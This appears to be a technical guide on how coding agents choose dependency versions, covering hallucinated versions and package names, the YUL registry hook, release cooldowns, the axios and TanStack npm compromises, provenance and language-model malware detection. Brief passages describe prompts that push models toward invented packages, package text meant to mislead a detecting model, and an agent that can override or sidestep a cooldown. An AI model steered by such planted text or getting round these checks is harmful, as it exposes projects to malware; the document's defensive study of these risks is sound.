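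Another count of the same dataset raises doubts about the underlying numbers. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found 2,128 new dependencies in 26,760 of the agents' pull requests, while the percentages from Singla and colleagues at Purdue imply about 24,000. Twist and Zhang covered only four language groups, but that can't easily explain an elevenfold gap. They found just 95 new dependencies in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, while Singla and colleagues attributed 71.8% of all changes to npm, the registry those projects use. The two teams' programs probably read manifest files very differently, and it isn't clear which count is more accurate.

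Agents chose vulnerable versions 924 times, and in about 800 of those cases a patched version already existed. A program that checked advisories before the merge could have flagged all 924 and, in most cases, offered an alternative. More than a third of the 924 needed a major-version upgrade, so switching wasn't always easy.

### Sonatype's tests of upgrade advice

The software company Sonatype has published two studies of the upgrade advice that models generate without external version data. Sonatype sells a service, Sonatype Guide, that supplies agents with this data, so it profits if readers conclude that models are unreliable without it. It also designed the security scores in both studies and used its own recommendations as the benchmark.

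In Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded*, GPT-5 recommended upgrades for 36,870 dependencies from business applications and rated its confidence in each recommendation. It named a version that doesn't exist in 27.76% of cases.

| GPT-5's stated confidence | Recommendations | Nonexistent versions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 23 | 1.69% |
| Medium | 23,463 | 4,504 | 19.20% |
| Low | 12,048 | 5,708 | 47.38% |

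GPT-5's confidence was informative, but it was high for less than 4% of the dependencies. A team that accepted only those answers would still have to find versions for the rest. Sonatype describes the high-confidence answers as 98% accurate, but this means only that the versions existed. Some may have been vulnerable or incompatible.

For 345 components, GPT-5 recommended versions with more vulnerabilities than the installed ones. It also recommended color 5.0.1 and color-string 2.1.1, releases in which attackers had hidden code that steals cryptocurrency. According to Sonatype, that attack took place after GPT-5's training data ended. If so, the model may have generated a plausible next version number that matched a real, malicious release. Checking that a version exists would not catch this kind of error.

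Always taking the latest version improved Sonatype's security score by 267%, compared with 120% for GPT-5's advice. But Sonatype estimated that this would cost nearly $30,000 and take 314 hours of developers' time per application, mainly because new major versions break existing code. The exact figures depend on Sonatype's own cost model, but always upgrading does create unnecessary work, because a project doesn't need the latest version of every package to be free of known vulnerabilities.

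Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* repeated the test with seven models and about 37,000 package versions. The older models recommended a version that didn't exist about one time in four. The newer models include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best of them did so about one time in 16. Over the same period, the share of answers that advised no change rose from about 17% to about 33%.

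Caution can't fully explain the improvement, although Sonatype attributes it to caution rather than better knowledge of versions. The newer models propose fewer upgrades, but the rounded figures imply that the share of those upgrades naming a nonexistent version also fell, from about 30% to about 9%, when "no change" answers are excluded.

### When "no change" is the wrong answer

About 93% to 95% of the "no change" answers were for packages without known vulnerabilities. Keeping the current version of such a package is often sensible, especially if it already works and has no newer release. Among the most cautious models, the remaining "no change" answers left about 800 to 900 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities in place.

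The models' reasons show why inaction can be an error. Sometimes a model advised no change because the installed version was released near the end of its training data, and it couldn't determine whether a newer patch existed. Models gave similar reasons for obscure packages and for packages with very frequent releases. In each case, a quick registry lookup could have supplied the missing information.

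A second model from another company is a poor check on such advice. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended no change for 603 components with a critical or high-severity vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro advised an upgrade for only 247 of them and also recommended no change for the other 356.

Sonatype estimates that about 10% of the remaining risk has no safe upgrade path and that another 20% requires an engineering decision. A pipeline therefore needs to distinguish "the installed version has no known vulnerability" from "no safe version exists" and "the check was inconclusive", because only the first is a reason to close an alert.

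In one place, the second study reports that applying all of a newer model's advice leaves about 4,100 to 4,200 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. In another, the total after applying all the advice ranges from about 10,830 to 14,325 across the seven models, for what it describes as the same set of components. The study doesn't explain the difference. Sonatype's claim that grounding removes 60% to 70% of the remaining risk is based on the larger totals, so that percentage shouldn't be applied to the smaller ones.

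Sonatype also tested grounding by giving GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, a tool that returned ranked upgrade candidates from Sonatype Guide. On 397 deliberately difficult components, the share of recommended versions that did not exist fell from 88.9% to 6.8%. Without the tool, the share was 32.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

This is good evidence that current data helped the small model. The 88.9% starting point is less informative, since Sonatype chose many of the components because GPT-5 Nano had already failed on them. Sonatype also didn't give the larger models the same tool, so the test can't show that model size stops mattering once data is available.

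GPT-5 Nano could still give a version number that doesn't exist, because it decided whether to call the tool and wrote the final answer itself. A program that checks that answer against the registry would catch all of the remaining 6.8%.

### YUL: checking versions before the agent writes them

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, built such a check into the software that runs a coding agent. Claude Code and some similar programs support hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points in the agent's work. A hook doesn't depend on the model remembering an instruction. YUL, released in November 2026, uses one as follows:

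1. The agent tries to write a manifest or to install a package at a specific version.
2. YUL intercepts the action before the file reaches the disk or the command runs.
3. It looks up the latest stable release of each declared package in the registry.
4. It blocks the action if a version is older than the latest release, if a version range excludes that release, or if the package doesn't exist.
5. It sends the agent a message with the correct version, and the agent tries again.

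Suppose an agent writes a Python manifest that lists NumPy 1.26.4, any pandas version below 3, and a package called numpyfast. YUL blocks all three. It proposes NumPy 2.5.4 and a pandas range that starts at 3.0.6, and it prompts the agent to replace numpyfast with a real package. It would accept "NumPy 2 or later", because that range includes the latest release.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode on 60 tasks, with three runs each. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning a dependency. The table shows how often the agents without YUL declared a stale version, excluding runs that didn't use the expected package.

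| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| All except GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |

The overall rates depend heavily on GitHub Actions. It has no package-manager command that fetches the latest version, so both agents wrote the version number from memory every time. They used v4 of a common action when v7.0.1 was the latest. For npm and PyPI, the agents mostly used commands such as `npm install` and `uv add`, which find the latest release automatically. The models Wang and colleagues tested had no such commands and often chose old Python versions.

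Looking up the latest version did not guarantee that an agent would choose it. DeepSeek twice used a Maven package search service with an outdated index. In another run, it found that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

In a separate set of runs with YUL installed, Claude again began with a stale version 42 times and DeepSeek 54 times. After YUL's message, Claude ended on the latest release in 39 of those runs (93%) and DeepSeek in 52 (96%). In two of Claude's three other runs, YUL missed the declaration because it was in a part of the manifest that YUL couldn't read. In the third, Claude kept an older version for compatibility.

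DeepSeek failed twice because it suspected that YUL's message was a prompt injection, partly since the message named releases that came out after the model's training. It raised this suspicion in 11 runs but usually accepted the new version, sometimes after checking it against GitHub. Claude never raised it. Claude Code's built-in instructions tell the model to treat feedback from hooks as coming from the user, while OpenCode presents the same text as an ordinary error message. A team that builds its own check should therefore make clear to the model where the message comes from.

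### Stale does not mean vulnerable

YUL's evaluation measured whether agents ended up on the latest release, not whether their projects became safer or still worked. An older version may have no known vulnerabilities, particularly if its maintainers still publish fixes for it. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research that found systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. An outdated dependency is therefore a useful warning sign, but it isn't necessarily dangerous.

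The latest release can also be vulnerable. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a separate requirements file, it left out most version numbers, and the researchers filled the gaps with the latest releases. GPT-5.4 had specified only about 176 versions, but the final set contained 427 with a known vulnerability, so at least 250 of the vulnerable versions must have been the latest releases at the time. A check that only tests whether a version is the latest would have accepted all of those releases.

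An old version is sometimes the right choice. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tasks, a project had to run on Java 7, and both agents usually chose an old release of the programming language Kotlin that still supported it. A hook that requires the latest release needs a way to record such exceptions, with the reason for each and a date to review it. Such a hook also conflicts with any rule that requires a waiting period before new releases are installed.

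YUL's correction for GitHub Actions replaces a tag such as v4 with a commit hash, so the team loses Dependabot's alerts for that action and needs another tool to match the hash to advisories.

YUL also checks the manifest rather than the installed packages. It accepts an open version range because the range allows the latest release, but a lockfile may still keep the project on an older one.

### Package names that don't exist

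Models also invent package names. This is mainly a danger when an agent replaces an abandoned or malicious package, or adds a helper library while repairing broken code. The risk is lower in an ordinary update because the manifest already contains the name.

A hallucinated version number normally fails to install, because only a package's maintainers can publish new versions of it. A hallucinated package name is riskier because anyone can register it. An attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they hallucinate and publish malware under those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

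*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on nearly 40,000 Python and JavaScript prompts each and checked the suggested package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were hallucinations, and every model had a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

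Attackers don't seem to have exploited this on a large scale. About 1% of the hallucinated names were registered within six months, and the accidental publication of Churilov's list did not detectably change that rate. But the models suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed. After the experiment, someone also registered one hallucinated name and published malware under it.

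Checking that a package name exists no longer helps once someone has registered it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 179 package suggestions from coding models run locally. Half of the flagged names existed on PyPI. They included `skimage`, the name programmers use in their code for the package that PyPI lists as `scikit-image`. An agent that installs the name it sees in the code would get a different package. The detector relied on suspicious metadata, so a flag doesn't prove that a package is malicious. For example, it flagged `taskgraph`, which belongs to Mozilla.

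### Tested defences against invented names

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences on eight small open models. The table shows the average share of invented package names for three of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model answers normally | 29.7% |
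| Greedy decoding | The model always picks its most probable next word or word fragment | 25.6% |
| Self-refinement | The model reviews and corrects its own answer up to five times | 25.6% |
| Retrieval | The prompt includes five relevant entries from the registry | 18.1% |

Retrieval, a form of grounding, worked best overall. It cut the rate by 11 points for Python and by more than 23 points for both Ruby and Rust. But for JavaScript, it raised the rate by an average of 12.7 points and made seven of the eight models worse. The researchers suspect a problem with the npm index or the retrieval settings. A team that adds retrieval should therefore measure the result for each language it uses.

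All the defences worked poorly when the prompt included an instruction to use an invented package. Mistral-7b was the most reliable model under normal prompts, where it invented 8–25% of package names, depending on the language. With the invented package in the prompt, that share rose to 47–77%. Retrieval and self-refinement usually helped most, but no defence brought any model's share below 55% for Ruby. The tested models had at most eight billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

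Retrieval changes what the model reads, but the model can still output any package name. A registry check on the finished answer can catch names that don't exist. When Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up, it tried to do so, but the YUL hook blocked the change. This was a single trial, but the result follows from the design because the hook doesn't read the prompt. The hook would not have blocked the package if an attacker had already registered it.

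### A procedure for choosing a version

These results suggest letting a program collect and check the possible versions, so that the model only chooses among those that pass. The checks below roughly follow the order of Wang and colleagues' test pipeline, which queried PyPI, then a vulnerability database, and then installed and tested the code.

1. **Record what is installed and why it should change.** The program reads the current version from the lockfile of the deployed build. A security fix and a routine update call for different choices later.
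2. **Get the list of releases from the registry.** It should query the registry itself rather than a separate search index, and drop test releases and any that the maintainers have withdrawn. If the agent wants a package that the project doesn't already use, a person should approve the name.
3. **Check every candidate against current advisories.** This includes the other packages that the candidate would install, and reports of malware as well as ordinary vulnerabilities. If the lookup fails, the result is "unknown", not "clean". If the team makes new releases wait, the program also drops those that are too recent.
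4. **Test compatibility.** The program removes versions that need a different language version or conflict with another dependency. It then installs the remaining candidates on an isolated machine without credentials, and runs the type checker and the project's tests.
5. **Choose from the remaining list.** For a security fix, the smallest version change that removes the vulnerability is usually the best default. For a routine update, it is usually the newest compatible release. The model can compare release notes and estimate how much code has to change, but it can't add a version to the list.
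6. **Check the result.** After the agent has made the change, the program reads the new lockfile and repeats the advisory check on the versions in it.

The web shop's second alert shows why the order matters. The shop's spreadsheet package, here called Gridmoss, depended on a vulnerable version of Zipwren, and no Gridmoss release accepted the fixed version, Zipwren 3.0.0. Some months later, Gridmoss has several new releases. The shop runs Gridmoss 5.2.0, and a model working from memory suggests upgrading to 5.2.9.

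| Gridmoss version | In the registry? | Zipwren version it installs | Other known vulnerabilities | Compatible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.9 | No | – | – | – | Rejected |
| 5.3.0 | Yes | 2.6.4 | None | Not tested | Rejected: Zipwren is still vulnerable |
| 5.4.1 | Yes | 3.0.2 | None | Yes, tests pass | Chosen |
| 6.0.0 | Yes | 3.0.2 | One, high severity | Not tested | Rejected |
| 6.1.0 | Yes, the latest | 3.0.2 | None | Needs a newer Node.js | Left for a later update |

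A program that checked only Gridmoss's own advisories would have accepted 5.3.0 and left the shop vulnerable. One that always took the latest version would have picked 6.1.0, which doesn't run on the shop's server. If 5.4.1 didn't exist, the correct answer would be "no safe version found". The alert would stay open, the supplier import page would stay off, and the program would search again whenever Gridmoss published a new release.

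## Deciding when a new release is safe to install

A version can exist in the registry, have no known vulnerability and pass every test, yet contain code that steals passwords. This happens when an attacker gains control of a package that many projects already trust and publishes a new release of it. Scanners that match versions against advisories miss the release in the first hours, because somebody must first discover the attack and publish an advisory.

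The simplest protection is a cooldown, a rule that a new release must have been public for a set number of days before anyone on the team installs it.

### The axios compromise

axios is a JavaScript package for sending web requests, with over 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious releases of it from the lead maintainer's account. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, reproduces parts of the maintainer's own post-mortem. The attacker had posed as a company founder, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then arranged a video call. During the call, a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer.

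Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, found that the source code of the compromised axios release, 1.14.1, was identical to that of 1.14.0. The attacker's only meaningful change was to add a dependency called plain-crypto-js, a near-copy of the legitimate crypto-js. npm runs install scripts automatically, and the one in plain-crypto-js downloaded another trojan. The script then deleted itself and replaced the package's manifest with a clean one, so someone who inspected the installed package afterwards would find no trace of it.

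| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | plain-crypto-js 4.2.0 appears, probably as a harmless copy |
| 30 March, 23:59 | Version 4.2.1 adds the malicious install script |
| 31 March, 00:21 | axios 1.14.1 appears and becomes the default version |
| About 01:00 | axios 0.30.4 appears, and outsiders first detect the attack |
| 01:38 | Another maintainer proposes marking the bad versions as deprecated |
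| 03:15 to 03:40 | npm removes both versions |

npm removed the releases at 03:15 according to the maintainer's post-mortem, about 03:30 according to Trend Micro, and about 03:40 according to Tafani-Dereeper. Version 1.14.1 was therefore available for roughly three hours, most of them after outsiders had noticed the attack. The attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete reports of the compromise. The first maintainer to respond didn't have the permissions to lock that account out and had to contact npm.

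Tafani-Dereeper reproduces a build log from 03:04 that includes a warning about one high-severity vulnerability but not the name of the affected package. Even if the warning was about axios, npm printed it after installing version 1.14.1, when the script could already have run.

### How update bots spread the release

The security company GitGuardian searched public repositories for the malicious versions. According to its *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, Dependabot made the first known update about five minutes after the release. At least 895 repositories moved to a malicious version, and 527 of them were still available when GitGuardian analysed them. Of those 527, 313 received the change through a direct push to a branch and 214 through a pull request.

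Bots opened 154 of those pull requests, including 111 by Dependabot and 30 by Renovate. Of the bots' pull requests, 95 reached the main branch, and bots merged 50 of them. In generator-jhipster, Dependabot proposed the update 40 minutes after the release, and an automatic rule merged it 16 minutes later. The rule accepted every Dependabot update except new major versions. Version 1.14.1 was numbered as a bug-fix release, so it counted as low-risk under the rule.

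These figures count changed files rather than infected machines, and they leave out private repositories. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* reports infections mainly on developers' workstations and in Docker containers. In containers and on many build machines, the Linux version of the trojan had a bug that made it crash after sending out lists of files. This limited the harm there, but teams can't count on future malware having a similar bug.

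There is much less evidence about coding agents. GitGuardian doesn't say how many of the axios updates came from them, but it describes one case from another March 2026 attack, on the Python library LiteLLM. A coding agent decided to update the lockfile of an experimental project, and the update downloaded and ran the malware. The infection was discovered only because the computer was under unusual load.

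OpenAI was among the companies affected by the axios compromise. The automated workflow that signs its macOS apps ran the compromised version, 1.14.1, while it had access to a signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably didn't obtain the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. OpenAI blamed the workflow's settings, which referred to an action by a movable tag instead of a fixed commit hash and set no minimum age for new packages.

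### Setting a cooldown

Any cooldown longer than about three and a half hours would have blocked both axios releases, provided that it applied on every machine that installed packages. Dependabot's default of three days would have prevented its routine pull requests, but GitHub introduced that default only in July. A seven-day wait looks like this in common tools:

| Tool | Setting for seven days |
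|---|---|
| Dependabot | `default-days: 7`, under `cooldown` |
| Renovate | `"minimumReleaseAge": "7 days"` |
| npm, from version 11.10.0 | `min-release-age=7` |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` |
| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate: "7d"` |
| uv (Python) | `exclude-newer = "7 days"` |

pnpm counts in minutes, so a person or agent who copies the 7 from npm's setting would create a wait of seven minutes.

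A cooldown in an update bot affects only the updates that the bot proposes. To cover cases where a developer or an agent runs `npm install`, the cooldown has to be set in npm itself. That setting can also block malicious transitive dependencies, such as the malicious version of plain-crypto-js, which was 22 minutes old when axios 1.14.1 appeared.

GitGuardian recommends setting a cooldown in every package manager on a machine, including those the team doesn't use, because an agent may run pip when the team has only configured uv. An agent can still override a cooldown, but this setup makes it less likely to bypass one by accident. A hook that requires the latest release, as YUL does, must also ignore releases that are still within the cooldown.

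A minimum release age protects only the devices that have it set. After the axios attack, OpenAI began adding the setting to its package managers. In May 2026, before it had finished, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) infected packages from the open-source project TanStack. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached two employees' devices that didn't have the new settings yet and stole a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download.

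Bots can also undo the protection of pinning GitHub Actions to a commit hash. During an attack on trivy-action, Renovate replaced the pinned hash in some repositories with a new one for the same version number, and the changed workflow then ran the attacker's code. GitGuardian recommends letting Renovate change a hash only when the version changes too.

### How long to wait, and who finds the malware

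Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) compares the axios attack with an earlier npm attack, s1ngularity, whose malicious packages were available for about four hours. Waiting twelve hours before installing a new release would have blocked both. Datadog treats that as a bare minimum and cites one week as the usual advice, while GitGuardian considers three to five days enough to block most attacks.

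These detection times come from attacks on popular, widely watched packages, and they exclude attacks that nobody has discovered. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) adds that advisories didn't cover all of them. Waiting a week doesn't protect against a package that stays undetected for months. Because the attackers created these packages themselves, rather than hijacking trusted ones, having a person approve every new package name is a better defence.

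A common objection to cooldowns is that somebody has to install a malicious release before anyone can discover it. If everyone waited a week, the attack would succeed a week later.

But someone has to examine a release to find malware in it, and they can do this without using the release in a real project. GitHub scans every new package version on npm. The first reports about axios that Tafani-Dereeper lists came from a researcher at StepSecurity, a company that looks for such attacks. npm also offers staged publishing, in which a release waits for a maintainer's approval before it becomes public. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can now approve a staged release only after the malware scan has finished.

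We are also a long way from every organisation waiting before it installs a new release. In Datadog's data, half of the organisations had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

The objection is stronger for malware that scanners don't recognise. In GitGuardian's LiteLLM case, the behaviour of an infected computer exposed the problem. Datadog expects patient attackers to delay their malware until the usual waiting period is over, and code that does nothing during installation takes longer to discover. A cooldown gives other people time to find an attack but doesn't guarantee that they will.

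### Zero days or seven

Suppose Paperleaf, the web shop's PDF package, has two new releases. Version 4.2.0 adds fonts, and version 4.1.2 fixes the flaw that lets customers copy files from the server. Unlike in the original story, the fix came out today and attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Should the shop install each release now or wait a week?

The answer depends on three probabilities, to which the example assigns invented values:

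- *m* is the chance that a new release is malicious, here 1 in 10,000.
- *c* is the share of malicious releases that someone catches within seven days, here 90%.
- *q* is the chance per day that an attacker breaks into the unpatched shop, here 1 in 1,000 for the exploited flaw and zero for the routine update.

If both kinds of attack do equal harm, the risks are approximately:

$$\text{install now} = m \qquad \text{wait seven days} = m(1-c) + 1-(1-q)^7$$

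The table shows how many of 100,000 such shops would suffer an attack.

| Release | Install now | Wait seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.0, routine update | 10 | 1 |
| 4.1.2, fix for an exploited flaw | 10 | 699 |

Waiting to install the routine update prevents nine of ten attacks and leaves the shop without new fonts for a week. Waiting to install the security fix prevents the same nine attacks but allows about 698 others through the old flaw.

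Under these assumptions, waiting for a fix is safer only if the daily chance of an attack is below about 1 in 78,000. The chance might be that low for a flaw that nobody has exploited, in a tool that only employees can reach. A team can also lower the chance by switching off the affected feature, and can then usually wait.

When attackers are exploiting a flaw in a feature that has to stay on, the team therefore needs a faster way to install the fix and some other evidence that a release only hours old is genuine.

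### What provenance proves

npm maintainers traditionally published releases with a long-lived token, a secret that an attacker could steal and reuse. In July 2025, npm introduced trusted publishing, which replaces the token. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges it for a credential that expires within minutes. npm also attaches provenance, a signed record of where and how the package was built.

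Valid provenance shows which repository and workflow produced a release, but not that the code is harmless or that the person who started the workflow was authorized to do so.

In the axios attack, the attacker published version 1.14.1 directly from a stolen account, whereas 1.14.0 had come from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing. npm accepted the release because setting up trusted publishing hadn't disabled direct publishing. GitHub considers it a useful warning sign when a package stops using trusted publishing. This sign exists only for packages that have used it before, however, and InfoQ (2026) describes adoption as uneven.

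Later attackers produced malicious releases with valid provenance. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the May worm the first documented case on npm. In June, another worm, Miasma, got into more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026), the attackers used a maintainer's account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches, separate copies of the code that they could change without touching the protected main one. Proulx explains that npm accepted the resulting packages because it checked the name of the workflow file but not the branch. The provenance correctly recorded the temporary branch, so an additional check could have compared it with the branch Red Hat normally used for releases, but nobody did this.

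In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. Suppose Paperleaf's maintainer set up trusted publishing for the repository `inkwell/paperleaf`, then renamed the `inkwell` account before publishing anything that way. Anyone could have claimed the old name, created a repository called `paperleaf` with a matching workflow file, and published a new version of the real package. GitHub includes each repository's permanent number in the identity token, but npm had stored only the name and ignored the number until the first successful release.

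Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Bloom carried out the full attack on a package of its own, and the resulting release had valid provenance. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

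Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. According to npm's documentation, quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), a new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's "immutable identity". The flaw never affected packages that had already been published from the configured repository.

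A team can hold a release if its provenance looks suspicious, for instance if it is missing when earlier releases had it, or if it names an unfamiliar branch or repository. But valid provenance alone is a poor reason to skip the cooldown.

### How well language models detect malicious packages

A language model can read a release within minutes of its publication. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*. They collected 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless packages but, to limit costs, tested detection on one file each from only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages.

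The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The models caught most of the malware but often flagged harmless packages too. They were much worse at naming the specific malicious behaviours, with a score of 0.48 across all 370 malicious packages.

The study included only ten malicious packages, so each miss lowers a model's detection rate by ten percentage points. It tested GPT-4.1 and twelve open models, some of them very small, so current models may well do better. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to select suspicious packages for human review.

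*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce false alarms. Existing tools wrongly flag 15% to 30% of harmless Python packages, partly because malware and ordinary software use many of the same functions. For example, three leading tools flagged a harmless package that encoded an image and requested data over the network. A malicious package used similar functions to encode the computer's list of user accounts and send it to a stranger's server.

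Guo and colleagues' system, PyGuard, uses a language model to describe what each step of a suspicious piece of code does. It then compares the sequence with patterns that the researchers extracted from other tools' mistakes. PyGuard was right 99.5% of the time and raised two false alarms, compared with 1,927 to 2,117 for existing tools. Most of its errors must therefore have been malware that it missed. Accuracy was still about 98% on disguised code and on npm packages. PyGuard also found 219 previously unreported malicious packages.

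About half the packages in Guo and colleagues' collection were malicious, a far higher share than an update pipeline encounters. Suppose 10 in 100,000 releases are malicious, as assumed earlier, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of malicious releases and 99% of harmless ones. It would catch about ten malicious releases and flag 1,000 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 100 would be real. That many false alarms is acceptable if the team responds to an alarm only by waiting longer or asking a person to look.

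A verdict of "clean" is harder to rely on, because neither test focused on hijacked releases of large, popular packages. Half of the malicious packages in Ryan and colleagues' test had 36 lines of code or fewer, and the models did worse on longer ones. In the axios attack, axios's own code contained nothing malicious, so a model would have had to read the new dependency as well. Attackers can also put text in a package to mislead the model.

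### A faster path for urgent fixes

Dependabot exempts security updates from its cooldown, but npm's minimum age applies to every release, so it can block the installation of a fix that Dependabot has just proposed. The team then needs a temporary exception for only that version of that package.

An attacker who controls a package could abuse this path by describing malware as an urgent fix. In the Paperleaf calculation, waiting becomes safer again if more than about one in 130 supposed fixes is malicious. The axios attacker, who controlled both the npm and the GitHub account, deleted the reports and could just as easily have written release notes about a critical vulnerability. An agent that relied on those notes would have installed the trojan sooner than one that followed the normal rule.

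The program that grants the exception should therefore look up the advisory itself, in a source that the package's maintainers can't edit alone, such as GitHub's reviewed advisories. The advisory has to list the installed version as vulnerable and the proposed version as patched. If it lists 4.1.2 as patched, the exception should cover only that version, because an attacker could publish a malicious 4.1.3 an hour later and rely on the same advisory.

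A genuine advisory doesn't prove that the package is clean, since an attacker could tamper with a real fix. The remaining checks look for such tampering. The table applies them to axios 1.14.1, as if its release notes had described it as a fix for a serious flaw.

| Check | Result for axios 1.14.1 |
|---|---|
| Does a reviewed advisory name this exact version as the fix? | No. The source code hadn't changed, so it couldn't have fixed anything |
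| Does the publishing method match the previous release? | No. Trusted publishing had been replaced by a personal login |
| Are the maintainers' contact details the same? | No. The lead maintainer's email address was new |
| Does the release add dependencies or install scripts? | Yes. It added plain-crypto-js, which had an install script |
| Does a test installation without credentials contact unknown servers? | Yes. The script downloaded a program from one |

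A program could have run the first four checks without executing any of the package's code. No single check is enough. For example, the Red Hat packages' publishing method looked normal unless someone also compared the branch. If any check fails or is inconclusive, the release should go back to the normal cooldown, and the team should switch off the vulnerable feature until a person has examined the release.

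## Reviewing and merging an automated upgrade

Once a release seems old enough and genuine enough to install, a person or program still has to decide whether to merge the pull request. A routine Dependabot update often changes one line of the manifest and a few lines of the lockfile, even if thousands of lines changed in the package itself.

### What the pull request leaves out

The reviewer typically sees two version numbers, the maintainers' release notes and the build result, and can easily miss four kinds of change.

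| Change | What appears in the pull request | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside the package | Only the version numbers and release notes | A comparison of the two published packages |
| New transitive dependencies | Extra entries in the lockfile | A list of package names that the old lockfile lacks |
| Install scripts | In npm, a `hasInstallScript` line in the lockfile | The new package's manifest, read without installing it |
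| Wider access to files or the network | Usually nothing | A test run that records files opened and servers contacted |

A transitive dependency, like the malicious one in the axios attack, appears in a pull request only as an entry in the lockfile, whose diff GitHub collapses by default.

A published package can contain code that isn't in its public repository, so reading the repository isn't always enough. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) calls such code "phantom artifacts" and describes Depdive, a tool that lists them separately and then measures how much of the remaining change was code reviewed before release.

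A package normally runs with the same rights as the program that loads it, so a new version can start opening network connections without requesting permission. Reviewers can see a permission change only if it affects the project's own files. For example, an agent repairing a broken build might edit one line to give an automated workflow write access to the repository. That line deserves more attention than most of the lines around it.

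### How people respond to update bots

Before coding agents were common, developers merged 65.42% of Dependabot's security updates, mostly within a day, according to a study cited in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022). But security updates made up only 6.9% of Dependabot's pull requests in the 2022 data, so most were routine.

The volume of automated pull requests is itself a problem. Kula (2025), in *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation*, reports over 75 million Dependabot pull requests in 2022 and proposes an AI agent that decides which ones a maintainer should see. Kula adds that maintainers must be able to check that the agent isn't leaving out critical fixes.

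*Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) gives more recent figures from Galaxy, a community that builds software for scientific workflows. Galaxy's developers merged 88.74% of pull requests written by people and 68.61% of Dependabot's. The median time to merge was about the same, at seven to eight hours. Some of Dependabot's pull requests become obsolete when a newer version comes out, so its lower merge rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers judged its updates to be worse.

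Dependabot offers reviewers one piece of outside evidence, a compatibility score. It is the share of other projects whose automated checks passed after the same update:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{projects whose checks passed}}{\text{projects that tried the same update}}$$

Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan (2024), in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management*, studied 618,045 Dependabot compatibility scores. Dependabot displays a score only if at least five projects have tried the update, and 83% of the updates had too few. Of the scores with enough projects, 76% were above 90%, so they did little to separate risky updates from safe ones.

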